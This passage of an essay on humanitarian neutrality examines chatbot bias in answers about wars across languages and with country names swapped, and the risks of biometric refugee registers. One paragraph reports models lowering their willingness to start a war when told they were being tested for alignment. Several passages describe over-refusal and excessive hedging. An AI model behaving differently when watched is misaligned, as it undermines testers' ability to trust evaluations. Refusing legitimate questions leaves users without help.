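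But the rule on hostilities also applies, because a checkpoint's location is military information too. If the helpline reports that an armed group moved forty fighters to a bridge this morning, the opposing army can read the same message. The group might then treat the agency as a source of intelligence and close the road to its ambulances.

The agency can reduce this conflict by separating what civilians need from what an attacker would want. It can say whether civilians are getting through on a road, which side controls it if local people already know, and when staff last confirmed this information. It can leave out troop numbers, weapons and new positions. It should give the same kind of information to civilians on both sides, and call each armed group by a plain name rather than "liberators" or "terrorists". Sometimes the detail that would save a family would also help an attack. Staff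 should decide those cases, because the agency is weighing one family's safety against its access to many others.

A general assistant faces the same danger but has no staff on the road. Its most truthful answer is often to say that it does not know the current situation and to name someone who might.

### Help my unit plan its supply route

Neutrality applies most clearly when a military unit asks the helpline assistant for a better supply route. Barber and Bowden explain that the principles exist to assure each party that aid will not give its opponent an advantage, and a better supply route is an advantage. The assistant should refuse such requests from every army and say openly that it is refusing. Deliberately giving the unit a bad route would be a lie and a way of fighting for the other side.

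An assistant that refuses the task can still tell the soldier how to stop a comrade's bleeding or how the law protects prisoners. Melzer says that the ICRC itself is ready to train parties to a conflict in complying with the law.

A company that runs a general assistant can't become neutral by helping both armies equally. The army with more trucks and better connections would gain more, and in any case the ICRC keeps its distance from all sides' military operations. Helping the army that the company thinks is defending people from aggression could be defensible, but it would mean taking sides.

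Even a company that wanted to refuse all armies would struggle to do it completely. A quartermaster can ask for the shortest route for five trucks between two towns without mentioning a war, and a baker might ask the same question. The company could therefore forbid its model from knowingly helping a military unit, but it couldn't promise that the model would never help one.

### The claim that neutrality is impossible

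If no model can be neutral, agencies should not promise that theirs will be. Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, is impossible in theory as well as in practice. They give four theoretical reasons:

- Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance.
- No point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are also political views.
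- Doing nothing favours the stronger side.
- Nobody can fully establish whether an act was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

Humanitarian agencies openly serve humanity and claim to be neutral only between the parties to a conflict, so the point that neutrality rests on values does little to weaken their position. The lack of a neutral midpoint also matters little, because an agency that declines to say who started a war isn't taking a position halfway between the armies. It can still take sides by accident through the name it uses for a town or an armed group, but it can correct that mistake.

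The objection that inaction favours the stronger side, which Terry used to make, is more serious. Whether it succeeds depends on what a neutral agency promises. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and considered only neutrality of effect undoubtedly impossible. An agency can follow the same procedure with both armies and aim to help neither, but it can't ensure that its work affects them equally, since food for a besieged town helps the town hold out. An agency that assures a commander that its aid will give the enemy no advantage is promising too much. It would be more honest to promise not to give any advantage intentionally or knowingly.

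Hidden intentions are also less of a problem than they seem. A commander judges an agency by what it says and does. An agency can likewise check a chatbot by swapping the two armies in a question and comparing the answers, without knowing what happens inside the model.

The technical part of the argument does apply to humanitarian neutrality. Training data and human raters introduce bias, and Fisher and colleagues point out that a model that is neutral on average may still give a biased reply, because its answers vary at random. If a helpline answered 2,000 questions about the war each week and took a side in one reply in a thousand, it would score very well on a test but still send about two partisan replies a week, either of which could end up on a commander's phone.

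Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree. This is sensible advice for building a model, but trust may not come in degrees in the same way. A single screenshot of a biased answer could be enough for an armed group to close a road to aid workers.

Eight ways to approximate neutrality have been proposed. In a single answer, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its own bias. A developer can make the whole system answer everyone alike, make it mirror each user's bias, or publish its biases. The last option is to have many systems with different biases, so that people can compare or choose among them.

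Several of these approaches would be useless to an aid agency. A helpline that blames one army takes a side even if it labels the answer as biased. A chatbot that mirrored each user's views would tell both sides they were right. If one agency's chatbot blamed a commander's army, he would not be reassured to hear that another agency's chatbot blamed his enemy. Presenting all viewpoints may suit a general assistant, but Fisher and colleagues warn that it can give weak claims the same weight as credible ones. In a war it can also spread propaganda.

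Refusal and indirect answers fit a helpline better, combined with what Fisher and colleagues call uniform neutrality. They write this as *M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*), meaning that model *M* gives roughly the same answer to question *x* when information about the user, such as their location, changes from *K* to *L*. Uniformity is not enough, because a chatbot that blamed the same army in every reply would satisfy the formula.

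Developers can also take neutrality too far. Fisher and colleagues asked models questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and thought direct answers were appropriate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7 percent. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6 percent of the time. Developers have long since replaced both models, and GPT-4o itself labelled the answers, including its own, so the exact figures matter little now. But a helpline assistant could make the same mistake if its system prompt simply said to avoid controversy. It might offer arguments on both sides when asked whether a soldier may kill a prisoner, even though international humanitarian law forbids this outright.

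## How language models answer questions about wars

Researchers have run paired-prompt tests on questions about wars, changing either the language of the question or the countries it names. They have studied the war in Ukraine far more than wars that get less news coverage.

### One war in 112 languages

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, how far they agreed with twenty statements about the war in Ukraine. The statements come in ten pairs. In the pair on responsibility, one statement blames NATO's expansion for the full-scale war and the other blames Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Other pairs concern Crimea, sanctions and the terms of a peace. Each model scored every statement ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 scores.

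Chupilkin then calculated each model's balance by subtracting its average agreement with the ten pro-Ukrainian statements from its average agreement with the ten pro-Russian ones. A model that rated the pro-Russian statements 20 out of 100 and the pro-Ukrainian ones 80 would have a balance of −60. The further the balance falls below zero, the more the model leans towards Ukraine.

Averaged over the three models, the answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. The balance was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −45.0 in Russian, −53.9 in Swedish and −42.7 in Mandarin. The lean was weakest in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, at −27.3.

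A negative balance does not by itself show bias. One pair compares Russia's historical ties to Crimea with Ukraine's internationally recognised borders, and an international lawyer would not rate those two claims equally. But the law and the history are the same in every language, so they can't explain why the balance changes with the language.

The differences resemble the world's political divisions over the war. Chupilkin gave each country the average balance of its official languages and compared these averages with three outside measures. Where the answers leaned less towards Ukraine, the public tended to have a better opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries in a 2024 Pew survey). Governments there also tended to support Ukraine less in six UN General Assembly votes (0.38 across 183 countries) and to give it less aid relative to the size of their economies (0.71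 across 41 donors). Based on the squares of these correlations, the balance accounts for about a third of the variation in opinion, 15 percent in votes and half in aid. The pattern appeared in all three models, and leaving out any one pair of statements hardly changed the order of the countries.

Chupilkin suggests that information warfare may be the cause, with each side spreading its account of the war in many languages and models repeating those accounts after they enter the training data. But the correlations would look the same if governments had spread nothing and people had only written their own opinions, and Chupilkin did not trace any account through training data. *Friend or Foe?* (2026), a study of models in Russian, Ukrainian and English, also predicts that the training text in each language describes the history differently.

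Poor language processing could also explain some of the results. A model that processes a language poorly may give statements middling scores regardless of which side they favour. This would pull the balance towards zero and make answers in that language look friendlier to Russia. The countries at that end of the ranking include the Central African Republic, Mali, the Maldives and Laos, whose national languages have relatively little text online. None of Chupilkin's checks rules this out. Software also produced and checked the translations, so some statements may differ slightly in meaning between languages. Neither problem is likely to explain the result in Russian or Mandarin, which models process well.

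The models had no system prompt and returned only a number, whereas a helpline chatbot writes sentences under an agency's instructions. A 25-point gap therefore doesn't measure how often a Russian speaker and a Ukrainian speaker would get conflicting replies from a helpline, but it is a good reason not to test a chatbot only in English.

### Death tolls in the language of the attacker

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, provided earlier evidence that the language of a question can affect the answer. They picked 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds. They gave GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, the date and place of each strike and asked how many people had died. They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

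GPT-3.5's estimates of deaths from strikes were 34 percent lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33 percent lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, each with a margin of error of 11 or 12 points. These figures replace the 27 percent that Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) gave in a preprint. In the attacker's language, GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny that the strike had happened or to describe a different event. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes on Kurds, it often described an incident in which Kurdish militants killed 13 Turks in a cave. The gap grows to more than 50 percent if denials and descriptions of other events are counted as zero deaths.

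Steinert and Kazenwadel checked GPT-3.5's figures for the Israeli strikes against Arabic news reports from the days after the strikes and found that they were too high in both languages. The news reports agreed with a widely used academic database of violent events. GPT-3.5 had probably attached the death tolls of larger, more famous attacks to smaller ones. The Turkish press had published a figure for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, which may be why the model's Turkish answers so often denied the strikes.

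A small repeat with GPT-4, using ten strikes from each conflict, suggested the same pattern. In newer work, Chupilkin found that language still affects the answers of models from 2026, and that the effect extends far beyond the languages of the warring sides. But Chupilkin measured agreement with opinions, so it is unclear whether current models still give different death tolls in different languages. A chatbot that searches the web could avoid GPT-3.5's mistake by finding a report of the right strike, but it could also repeat the old pattern if it searches in Turkish and finds nothing.

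### The same bombing with the countries swapped

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) kept the language fixed and changed the countries. It used 61 scenarios, each describing a violation of international law, with blanks for the attacker and the target. In one, a country's armed forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building in an invented town to hit a single suspected militant. The bomb kills 106 civilians, 42 of them children. A model is given this scenario once with Russia bombing Ukrainians and once with Ukraine bombing Russians, and nothing else changes.

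The model then gets one of four tasks: classify the act under the law, rate its severity from 1 to 10, make the best legal case for the attacker, or make the best case for the target. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compares the two answers for differences in five things: loaded wording, how serious the harm sounds, depth of argument, the legal standards applied, and who gets the blame. It scores each of the five from 0 (equal treatment) to 3 (for example, opposite legal conclusions from identical facts), for a total of 0 to 15. Claude scores every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed, and Abboud and colleagues take the average.

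The researchers tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 5,600 pairs of prompts. The prompts covered 32 pairs of countries. Half of these pairs were in conflict or political tension, such as India and Pakistan or Serbia and Kosovo. The other half were controls, either at peace, like France and Germany, or invented, like Valdoria and Kestran.

All seven models treated the countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. Their average scores on those countries ranged from 2.87 to 4.96, 0.50 to 2.11 points above their scores on the controls. China–Taiwan and Russia–Ukraine had the highest scores, at 5.3 and 5.2, and Ethiopia–Eritrea had the lowest, at 2.9. Wording, severity and blame accounted for most of the increase. Depth of argument also varied a lot, but almost as much for France and Germany.

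The models' answers were gentler on Ukraine than on Russia in 176 comparisons and gentler on Russia in 28. They favoured Israel over Iran by 171 to 22. For Israel and Palestine, the direction depended on how Abboud and colleagues prompted Claude, which judged the answers, so this test does not show that models favour either. Some of the differences also shrank when the researchers hid the countries' names from Claude, so part of the measured favouritism may come from the judge.

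Some of the differences would be easy to miss. In a scenario about an army that abducts children and makes them fight, Mistral-Small-3.2 began its answer in almost the same words whether the army was Azerbaijan's or Armenia's, but it later raised the possibility of genocide only when the army was Azerbaijan's.

A model can have a low score without being useful. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score of the seven, partly because it refused 21 percent of the requests and usually refused both versions. A helpline that did this would be even-handed, but it wouldn't explain the law to witnesses on either side.

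Abboud and colleagues also added a line in which the user claims to be a law student from one of the two countries. The answers changed, but nearly as often against the user's country as in its favour, and the net shift was significant in only one model. This is mildly reassuring for an agency that worries that its chatbot will tell each side what it wants to hear. But the experiment used only single questions in English, so it can't show what happens when the user writes in the language of one side.

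### How forecasts describe two armies

A chatbot can also pick up a slant from the news it reads while answering. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, using 111 prediction markets about Ukraine, where people bet on events such as the capture of a town. The price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The researchers had four models forecast these prices, varied what the models could read, and collected about 93,000 forecasts.

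Three of the models did not know how the events had turned out. With little more than market data, they overestimated the chance of a Russian capture by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with the market price a week later. With English-language news, a war map and traders' comments, the error grew to 3.4 points. When models raised their estimates of the chance of capture in response to this material, the change was wrong 64 to 72 percent of the time. The fourth model made this mistake just as often, although it had seen the real outcomes in training. Khandoga and colleagues therefore trace the error mainly to the sources rather than the models. The effect did not appear in forecasts about diplomacy.

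They also counted phrases in 444 of the models' written explanations. "Advance into" appeared 77 times near a mention of Russia and never near a mention of Ukraine. "If Russia succeeds" appeared 60 times, while "if Ukraine succeeds" did not appear.

Some of this imbalance is probably accurate. Many of the markets were about whether Russia would take a town, and a model that answers such a question has to write about Russia advancing. Using the verb equally often for both armies would misdescribe the fighting. The missing phrase about Ukrainian success is harder to excuse, because a defender also succeeds if it holds the town.

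Khandoga and colleagues tried to correct the slant by adding Ukrainian military sources, including reports from the General Staff and Telegram channels run by serving officers. The average error fell only from 3.4 to 3.2 points. A neutral agency could hardly rely on one army's officers for information about the front, even if the correction had worked better. It would need sources from both sides or from neither, and Khandoga and colleagues did not test a mixture from both sides.

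### Bias, real differences and chance

When two answers differ, the model may be biased, the two cases may be different, or the model may have worded its answer differently by chance. Abboud and colleagues measured the effect of chance by changing only the opening line of a prompt, from "Consider the following scenario" to "Please consider the following scenario", and scoring the differences in the usual way.

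| Average difference, from 0 to 15 | Opening line reworded | Countries swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in conflict or tension | 2.54 | 3.78 |
| Countries at peace or invented | 2.25 | 2.82 |

About two-thirds of the difference between answers about Russia and Ukraine, or any other pair in conflict or tension, would therefore have appeared without any swap. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) found a similar problem when it had models label conflict events in West Africa. One model, Olmo, changed its label in 37.5 percent of cases when the wording made an actor sound illegitimate, and in 36.7 percent when the text only added where the information came from. If an aid worker asks a chatbot about each army once, a difference between the answers is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot treats the armies differently.

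Real differences between countries are harder to deal with, because repeating the question doesn't remove them. When the story had Saudi Arabia dropping the 2,000-pound bomb and killing Yemenis, the model Qwen3.5-397B accepted it. When Yemen dropped the bomb, the model added that Yemen's forces have no capacity to drop such bombs. It reached the same legal conclusion both times, and its remark may well be true, but it questioned only the accusation against Yemen. In 22 percent of the country pairs in conflict or tension, a smaller model from the same family rejected the story for just one of the two countries. Telling it to assume that the stated facts were accurate lowered its score by about a point. Comparisons between languages mostly avoid this problem, because the facts of a strike, such as the number of people killed, are the same in Hebrew as in Arabic.

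The judge can also introduce errors. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026), three models labelled the BBC's coverage of the Israel–Hamas war and placed 42, 35 and 84 percent of it in the political centre. Abboud and colleagues checked their judge, Claude, against two people. Claude agreed with them fairly well on randomly chosen pairs (0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.81 between the two people), but much less on pairs chosen for their difficulty.

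Models may also answer differently when a prompt suggests that they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), Chupilkin had 20 models play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that said they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for all 20 models. They also gave less weight to the chance of winning, and civilian deaths replaced it as the most important factor for nine of them. Few testers would state their purpose so directly, and deciding whether to start a war differs from explaining one to a refugee. Still, a list of matched questions about two armies looks like a test, and a chatbot might answer it more carefully than a hurried message from someone at a checkpoint.

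### Equal treatment or fidelity to the facts

Researchers have to decide what an unbiased answer would be before they can call a difference biased. Abboud and colleagues consider an answer unbiased if it stays the same when the countries switch places. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, reject this standard for countries. They argue that people deserve equal treatment whatever group they belong to, but that states behave differently from one another and a model that assumed otherwise would be unrealistic. They call a model unbiased if it describes each country as it actually is.

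The researchers took facts from 722 UN Security Council records and tested four older models on the Council's five permanent members. In the most convincing of their five tests, a model voted as a given country on 66 draft resolutions that had failed, and the researchers compared its votes with the real ones. All four models made the United States, Britain and France more supportive of the drafts than they really were. GPT-4o-mini made China and Russia far too hostile, while the other three models made China too supportive and came fairly close on Russia.

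The benchmark uses recorded votes, which are matters of fact, but parts of it depend on judgement. To rank the five countries by how cooperative they are, Choi and colleagues add half a point for a vote in favour and subtract one point for a vote against. They also discount a country's support for its own proposals. Under this scoring, China ranks first in maintaining peace and security, and Russia ranks last. Different weights might change the order, and the models' apparent bias against China could then shrink or grow.

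In another test, Choi and colleagues tell the model that a resolution failed because of a veto, although it passed, and ask which country cast the veto. They count every answer as bias against the country named, since none of the five had voted against the resolution. But the model has to name a country, and a model that followed the voting record would name one that often votes against resolutions. All four models almost never named Britain, and three named Russia most often. Counting answers this way treats the five countries as equally likely to have cast the veto, a standard the benchmark's designers rejected.

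Humanitarian neutrality requires applying the same standard to every party. The results may still differ, since one army may have shelled more clinics than the other.

A chatbot could say accurately who started a war and still breach neutrality, by involving the agency in a controversy that the agency has promised to stay out of. A country's record is also a poor guide to a new event. If a shell hits a market tonight and nobody knows who fired it, an army's history of shelling markets is a reason to suspect it. But a helpline that named that army because of its history would be accusing it without evidence, much as the models did when they attributed vetoes to Russia that it never cast.

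An answer can meet the standard of equal treatment and still be inaccurate. GPT-3.5 could have passed a test of equal treatment by giving the same inflated death toll in Hebrew and Arabic. An agency therefore has to check accuracy separately, as part of its duty not to mislead the people it serves.

The two requirements can conflict when a tester swaps the armies in a question, as they did over Yemen's bombs, but they agree when only the language changes, because the right answer is then the same for everyone. The model's doubt about the accusation against Yemen would be fair if it also doubted an equally implausible accusation against Saudi Arabia. Swapping the names can't show whether it would, because a story that is far-fetched about Yemen becomes believable about Saudi Arabia. A tester would have to write a different accusation for each country and make both about equally hard to believe.

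## Biometric registration of refugees

If an army obtains refugees' fingerprints, the agency that collected them can't take them back, and the refugees can't change them. Fingerprint, iris and face recognition also make mistakes, which can send someone home from a food distribution with nothing. The humanitarian principles therefore apply both to how evenly the matching works for different people and to who could end up with the records.

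### How matching works

Simprints' *A Responsible Biometric Deployment Handbook* (2023) treats enrolment, verification and identification as separate tasks. At enrolment, a clerk scans a person's fingers, and the software rejects any image that is too faint or blurred. It then finds features such as the points where ridges end or split, and stores their positions in a record called a template. The agency links the template to the person's name, family and rations. Someone whose fingers are missing, bandaged or worn smooth may fail at this stage and never be registered.

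Verification at a distribution point is a one-to-one comparison. The person shows a card or gives a number and puts a finger on the reader, and the system compares the scan with the template filed under that card or number. Two scans of the same finger are never identical, because the finger lands at a different angle or the skin is dry. The system therefore accepts a scan if its similarity to the template reaches a threshold, which is 95 percent in an example from Swissinfo. A false non-match occurs when the right person scores below the threshold.

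A search for duplicates is a one-to-many comparison. The software checks a new template against every other template in the register to see whether the same person has already enrolled under another name. It makes so many comparisons that the match threshold has to be much stricter than at the distribution point.

### Errors among a million people

Suppose an agency registers a million people and hands out food once a month. If its biometric scanners have a false non-match rate of 1 percent, they will wrongly reject 10,000 people on the first attempt each month.

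Age and decades of farm work wear down the ridges on people's fingers, so a second scan will often fail for the same reason as the first. If these failures happened purely by chance, a second scan would recognise all but 100 of the 10,000. Suppose the readers fail 5.5 percent of the time for 100,000 older farmers and labourers, and 0.5 percent of the time for the other 900,000 people. That makes 5,500 failures in the first group and 4,500 in the second. The overall rate is still 1 percent, but the readers are eleven times as likely to fail for someone in the first group.

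The duplicate search compares every pair of people, so its false matches grow with the square of the register's size. A million people form about 500 billion pairs. Even if the software wrongly matches only one pair in a billion, it produces 500 false pairs and wrongly flags about 1,000 people, a false duplicate rate of 0.1 percent. If the agency merged its list with another of the same size, that number would rise to about 4,000. If 4,000 of the original million really had registered twice and the search found them all, one in five of the people it flagged would still be wrongly flagged.

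Impartiality then depends on what staff do. Someone whose scan fails needs another way to collect the same ration on the same day, such as another finger, a photograph or a neighbour who can vouch for them. If the fallback is a trip to an office in the next town, the ration becomes harder for the old farmer to get, for a reason unrelated to need. The agency also has to offer the fallback to people who could not enrol at all. Rations should continue while a member of staff checks suspected duplicates by comparing photographs and family details.

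The fallback can't be so easy that anyone with a stolen card can get through by claiming a failed scan. Staff therefore have to record each use. If they also record age and occupation, they can see whether the readers fail more often for some groups. At five minutes a case, 10,000 failed scans would take about 830 hours of staff time per distribution. If an agency budgets for the scanners but not for those hours, it is in effect choosing to send some people away.

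### What biometrics can prevent

The strongest practical argument for biometrics is that they can help detect fraud. In December 2018 the World Food Programme (WFP) discovered that a local partner connected to the Houthi authorities in Yemen was systematically diverting donated food, according to Reuters' *Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve* (2019). An internal audit by WFP (2022) found that staff in northern Yemen used spreadsheets to look for duplicates within each partner's list and between partners in the same governorate, but not across governorates. People also used several types of identity document. A family could therefore register in two governorates with little risk of discovery. A fingerprint search would probably have found the duplicate.

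Biometrics can't stop people from stealing food before it reaches a distribution point, although a count of the people who collected rations may reveal that a load never arrived. The auditors also described allegations that people had swapped or diverted food along the supply chain. In 2021 half of WFP's food in Yemen went straight from ports and mills to the final distribution points, which sometimes limited WFP's ability to monitor it in transit.

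A match also proves only that someone is the person who registered, not that they are hungry. Fingerprints would not have corrected the problem that an evaluation by WFP (2025) found in Yemen, where some households had stayed on food lists for years without having to show that they still qualified, while newly displaced people got a single emergency distribution.

Speed is a more modest benefit. A scan takes seconds, while a clerk with a paper list may have to look for a name under several spellings. The time saved depends on how many scans fail.

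For people without papers, a biometric record can also serve as proof of identity. Most Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh have no official document showing that they come from Myanmar, which denies them citizenship. After registering, they received cards that served as valid identification and gave them access to food and health care. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) acknowledges this benefit but condemns the sharing of their data.

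### Yemen: who controls the register

WFP responded to the thefts in Yemen by registering people in Houthi areas by iris, fingerprint or face, as it already did in areas held by the internationally recognised government. Reuters reported that in early April 2019 Houthi leaders asked it to stop, after realising that the system bypassed their supervision. They wanted a welfare agency in Sana'a, the capital, to run the process, and said that WFP's insistence on controlling the data broke Yemeni law. A senior Houthi leader also objected that WFP took money from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which led the alliance fighting the Houthis. A few months earlier, WFP had signed a contract with Palantir, an American data company with military customers.

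WFP replied that it was independent regardless of who funded it, and that it needed the system to verify that food reached hungry people. In June it partially suspended aid, a step that WFP's *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen* called a last resort. WFP resumed food aid to 850,000 people in Sana'a in August, when the Houthis gave guarantees about delivery and agreed to a new registration process, according to UN News' *UN food aid to Yemen will fully resume after two-month break* (2019).

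The agreement achieved little. WFP and the Houthi authorities set up a joint data centre, and a pilot registered about 60,000 people by June 2021. A year later, WFP's auditors found that the authorities had not approved the plan to register 9.6 million more and had made onerous demands about where WFP kept the data. WFP had run the pilot without first assessing the risks to people's privacy in the north. By then the recognised government had also told local officials not to permit biometric registration. Both sides in the war had blocked it, which suggests that the Houthis had reasons to object besides wanting to keep stealing food, though that may have been one of them.

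In late 2023 WFP paused general food aid in the north because it was short of money and could not agree with the Houthi authorities on whom to feed. Disagreement over data sharing and control was one of the obstacles in those talks. The WFP evaluation found that the pause had damaged perceptions of WFP's neutrality and independence.

*Yemen* (Hallam, 2026) reported that WFP shut down its northern operations in January 2026. WFP (2026) wrote in May that 38 of its staff were still detained there and that it had just finished collecting data on more than 1.5 million people in government areas. It stressed data protection in its summary but did not specify whether the data included biometrics. The summary also shows families going through verification in Hodeidah governorate, on the Red Sea. *World Food Programme ramps up response in Yemen as hunger fears escalate* (Slodkowski, 2026) reported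 that Houthi fighters seized the Red Sea coast in September. Some of the people whom WFP registered in government areas may therefore now live under Houthi control. The fighting continued, and *Yemen* (Global Issues, 2026) reported that WFP was expanding emergency aid in three southern governorates in late November.

In Yemen, WFP could not fully satisfy the Houthis without giving up some of its neutrality and some of its independence. If it had let them run the register, one party to the conflict would have controlled a list of millions of people and decided who was on it. When WFP insisted on running the register itself, the Houthis saw it as backed by their enemies' money. Suspending aid also deprived hungry people of food, which WFP could justify only if the controls would eventually get more food to people like them.

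### The Rohingya: data passed to the country they fled

Data collected from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh reached the government they had fled. From June 2018, UNHCR and Bangladesh jointly registered the refugees, taking fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of each family's origins. Bangladesh then sent Myanmar lists of at least 830,000 names, including photographs and thumbprint images, so that Myanmar could assess who could return. UNHCR confirmed that the data in the lists sent from 2019 onwards came from the joint registration. Myanmar cleared about 42,000 people for return.

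Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 of the refugees. All but one said staff had told them they were registering for the card that gave access to aid, and had not asked for their consent to share data with Myanmar. The remaining refugee agreed because he thought he would otherwise lose the card. Another man found a box marked "yes" on his receipt, next to a question he said nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. Twenty-one learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return and hid in other camps for fear that Bangladesh would force them back. Bangladesh had not done so by the time of the report.

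UNHCR denied breaking its rules. It said that staff had asked refugees separately about sharing their data, that refugees could refuse and still get the card, and that it had found no resulting harm. It conceded that a fuller explanation might have helped some refugees understand better. According to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group*, UNHCR also said it had clear policies for keeping the data safe.

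UNHCR had a serious reason for wanting Myanmar to recognise these families, because a family can hardly use its right to return if Myanmar denies that it ever lived there. But a family can have that right and still not want its thumbprints sent to Myanmar while the persecution continues. Human Rights Watch interviewed only 24 people, most of whom were on the lists, so we can't tell from the interviews how many refugees misunderstood. The criticism also rests on the fact that the receipts were in English and on UNHCR's admission that it had not carried out a full data protection assessment. Human Rights Watch's main recommendation, to register people for aid and for return in separate exercises, would have avoided most of the confusion.

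Humanity is the main principle at stake, because it includes respect for the person, and someone who needs food can't freely refuse to answer a question when answering seems to be a condition of getting it. In April 2025 Bangladesh's government announced that Myanmar had confirmed 180,000 people from the lists as eligible to return. By then the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, had taken most of the area they came from, so Myanmar's government, which held their records, could no longer guarantee their safety there even if it had wanted to.

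### Kenya: a correct match and a wrong conclusion

In Kenya, fingerprint matching worked, but harm came from what officials inferred from the matches. During droughts from the 1990s onwards, Kenyan families of Somali ethnicity went to refugee camps for food and registered as refugees. UNHCR ran registration for the government and, after 2007, collected fingerprints. About 40,000 Kenyans were registered as refugees, many when they were small children.

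When these children turned 18 and applied for the national identity card, officials checked their fingerprints against the refugee register and rejected anyone who appeared in it. Human Rights Watch's *Victory for Kenyans Denied Citizenship* (2025) reports that without a card they could not open a bank account, buy a SIM card or work legally. It also reports that police held two of them overnight at a checkpoint while they were on their way to discuss the problem with members of parliament.

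UNHCR gave the government access to its registration system in 2016 without telling the people registered in it, and it had no procedure for them to remove their records. UNHCR says it referred everyone it registered to the national registration bureau, which took its own fingerprints and could have identified the Kenyans. That would make the bureau partly responsible, but it doesn't explain why someone whose parents had enrolled them at the age of two couldn't have their record removed.

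In January 2025 the High Court in Garissa gave the government 60 days to take Kenyans it had already vetted off the refugee register, and ordered it to restart vetting for the others. Progress has been slow. According to the refugee commissioner's figures for April 2026, reported in *Stateless at Home* (Okata, 2026), officials had cleared at least 14,000 people since 2019 and still had 26,000 to go. Adan Gure, who passed vetting in 2020, was still waiting for a card.

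This is partly a failure of impartiality. Hungry Kenyans registered as refugees because refugees were getting food, so aid depended on nationality as well as need. A fraud investigator would count these 40,000 registrations as successful detections, but an agency guided by need alone would see many of them as evidence that it had wrongly excluded people from aid.

### Afghanistan: military records and aid records

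When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, The Intercept reported that they had seized handheld devices that American forces had used to scan irises, fingerprints and faces. Eileen Guo and Hikmat Noori then wrote in MIT Technology Review that the Afghan army and police payroll database was a bigger danger. It held some 40 items on each of about half a million people, including the names of relatives and of elders who had vouched for recruits. The US Defense Department told Guo and Noori that it had taken precautions and that its own data were not at risk of misuse.

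From 2002, UNHCR scanned the irises of Afghans returning from Pakistan so that nobody could collect the return grant twice. The reports about the seized military devices and the payroll database, neither of which held aid records, did not show that the Taliban had obtained UNHCR's scans. People who retell the story as one of aid agencies betraying Afghans are confusing different databases.

The case still matters for neutrality because a villager whose eyes are scanned by a soldier one year and by an aid worker the next cannot know that the two records are separate. The agency has to keep them separate by refusing to share devices, suppliers' accounts or search results with any army, and it has to be able to prove that they are separate. The danger also lasts, because a fingerprint taken in 2010 still identifies the same person today.

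### Gaza: reported screening at food sites

Biometric screening in Gaza is the least certain of these cases. The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an Israeli-backed American organisation, opened food sites there in May 2025. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2025), two private American companies ran the sites in coordination with the Israeli military, although the companies said they were independent of any government. Israeli officials said one advantage of the new system was the chance to exclude anyone connected with Hamas, according to RNZ (2025). Aid groups briefed on the plans said everyone would have to submit to facial recognition. A UNICEF spokesperson, quoted in Biometric Update's *Israel seeks funding for plan to require facial recognition*, said the plan went against basic humanitarian principles.

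Accounts differ on whether the sites used facial recognition. In Associated Press' *U.S. contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo* (2025), a contractor said that some cameras ran it, and that a screen showed the name and age of a person of interest if the system already held them. Two contractors said American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched the footage together. Safe Reach Solutions, the company that ran the logistics, said it had never used biometrics and did not gather intelligence. The reporters could not verify the contractor's account, but they saw video feeds labelled "analytics" and an internal company report about a card with photographs of people the company considered persons of interest.

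The internal report is better evidence than the claim about the software, and it is enough to raise the question of neutrality. Whether or not a computer did the matching, staff photographed some of the people collecting food as suspects. In August 2025 GHF also began a trial in which people could reserve food online with personal details and photo ID. *The Cost of Aid* (Southey, 2025) argues that this was voluntary only in name, because people who withheld their data risked going without food. Southey treats the transfer of such data to the Israeli military's targeting systems as possible but unproven.

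GHF's first director, Jake Wood, resigned just before the sites opened, saying the plan could not be carried out in keeping with the four humanitarian principles. GHF announced in November 2025 that it was ending its work in Gaza. What happened to the photographs and reservation data is still an important question for the people recorded in them.

### How a register can threaten neutrality

In Yemen, Bangladesh and Kenya, the agencies did not intend to help one side or harm anyone. Their intentions matter when people assign blame, but less to neutrality, which depends on whether the parties can trust the agency. Suppose the agency in the invented town fingerprints everyone who comes for food, and the other army then takes the town. Its officers find a register of people who lived under the enemy, with their relatives and addresses. The register includes the woman who fled with her two children,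 and her husband's surname. The agency meant only to stop people from collecting rations twice, but it has given this army an advantage.

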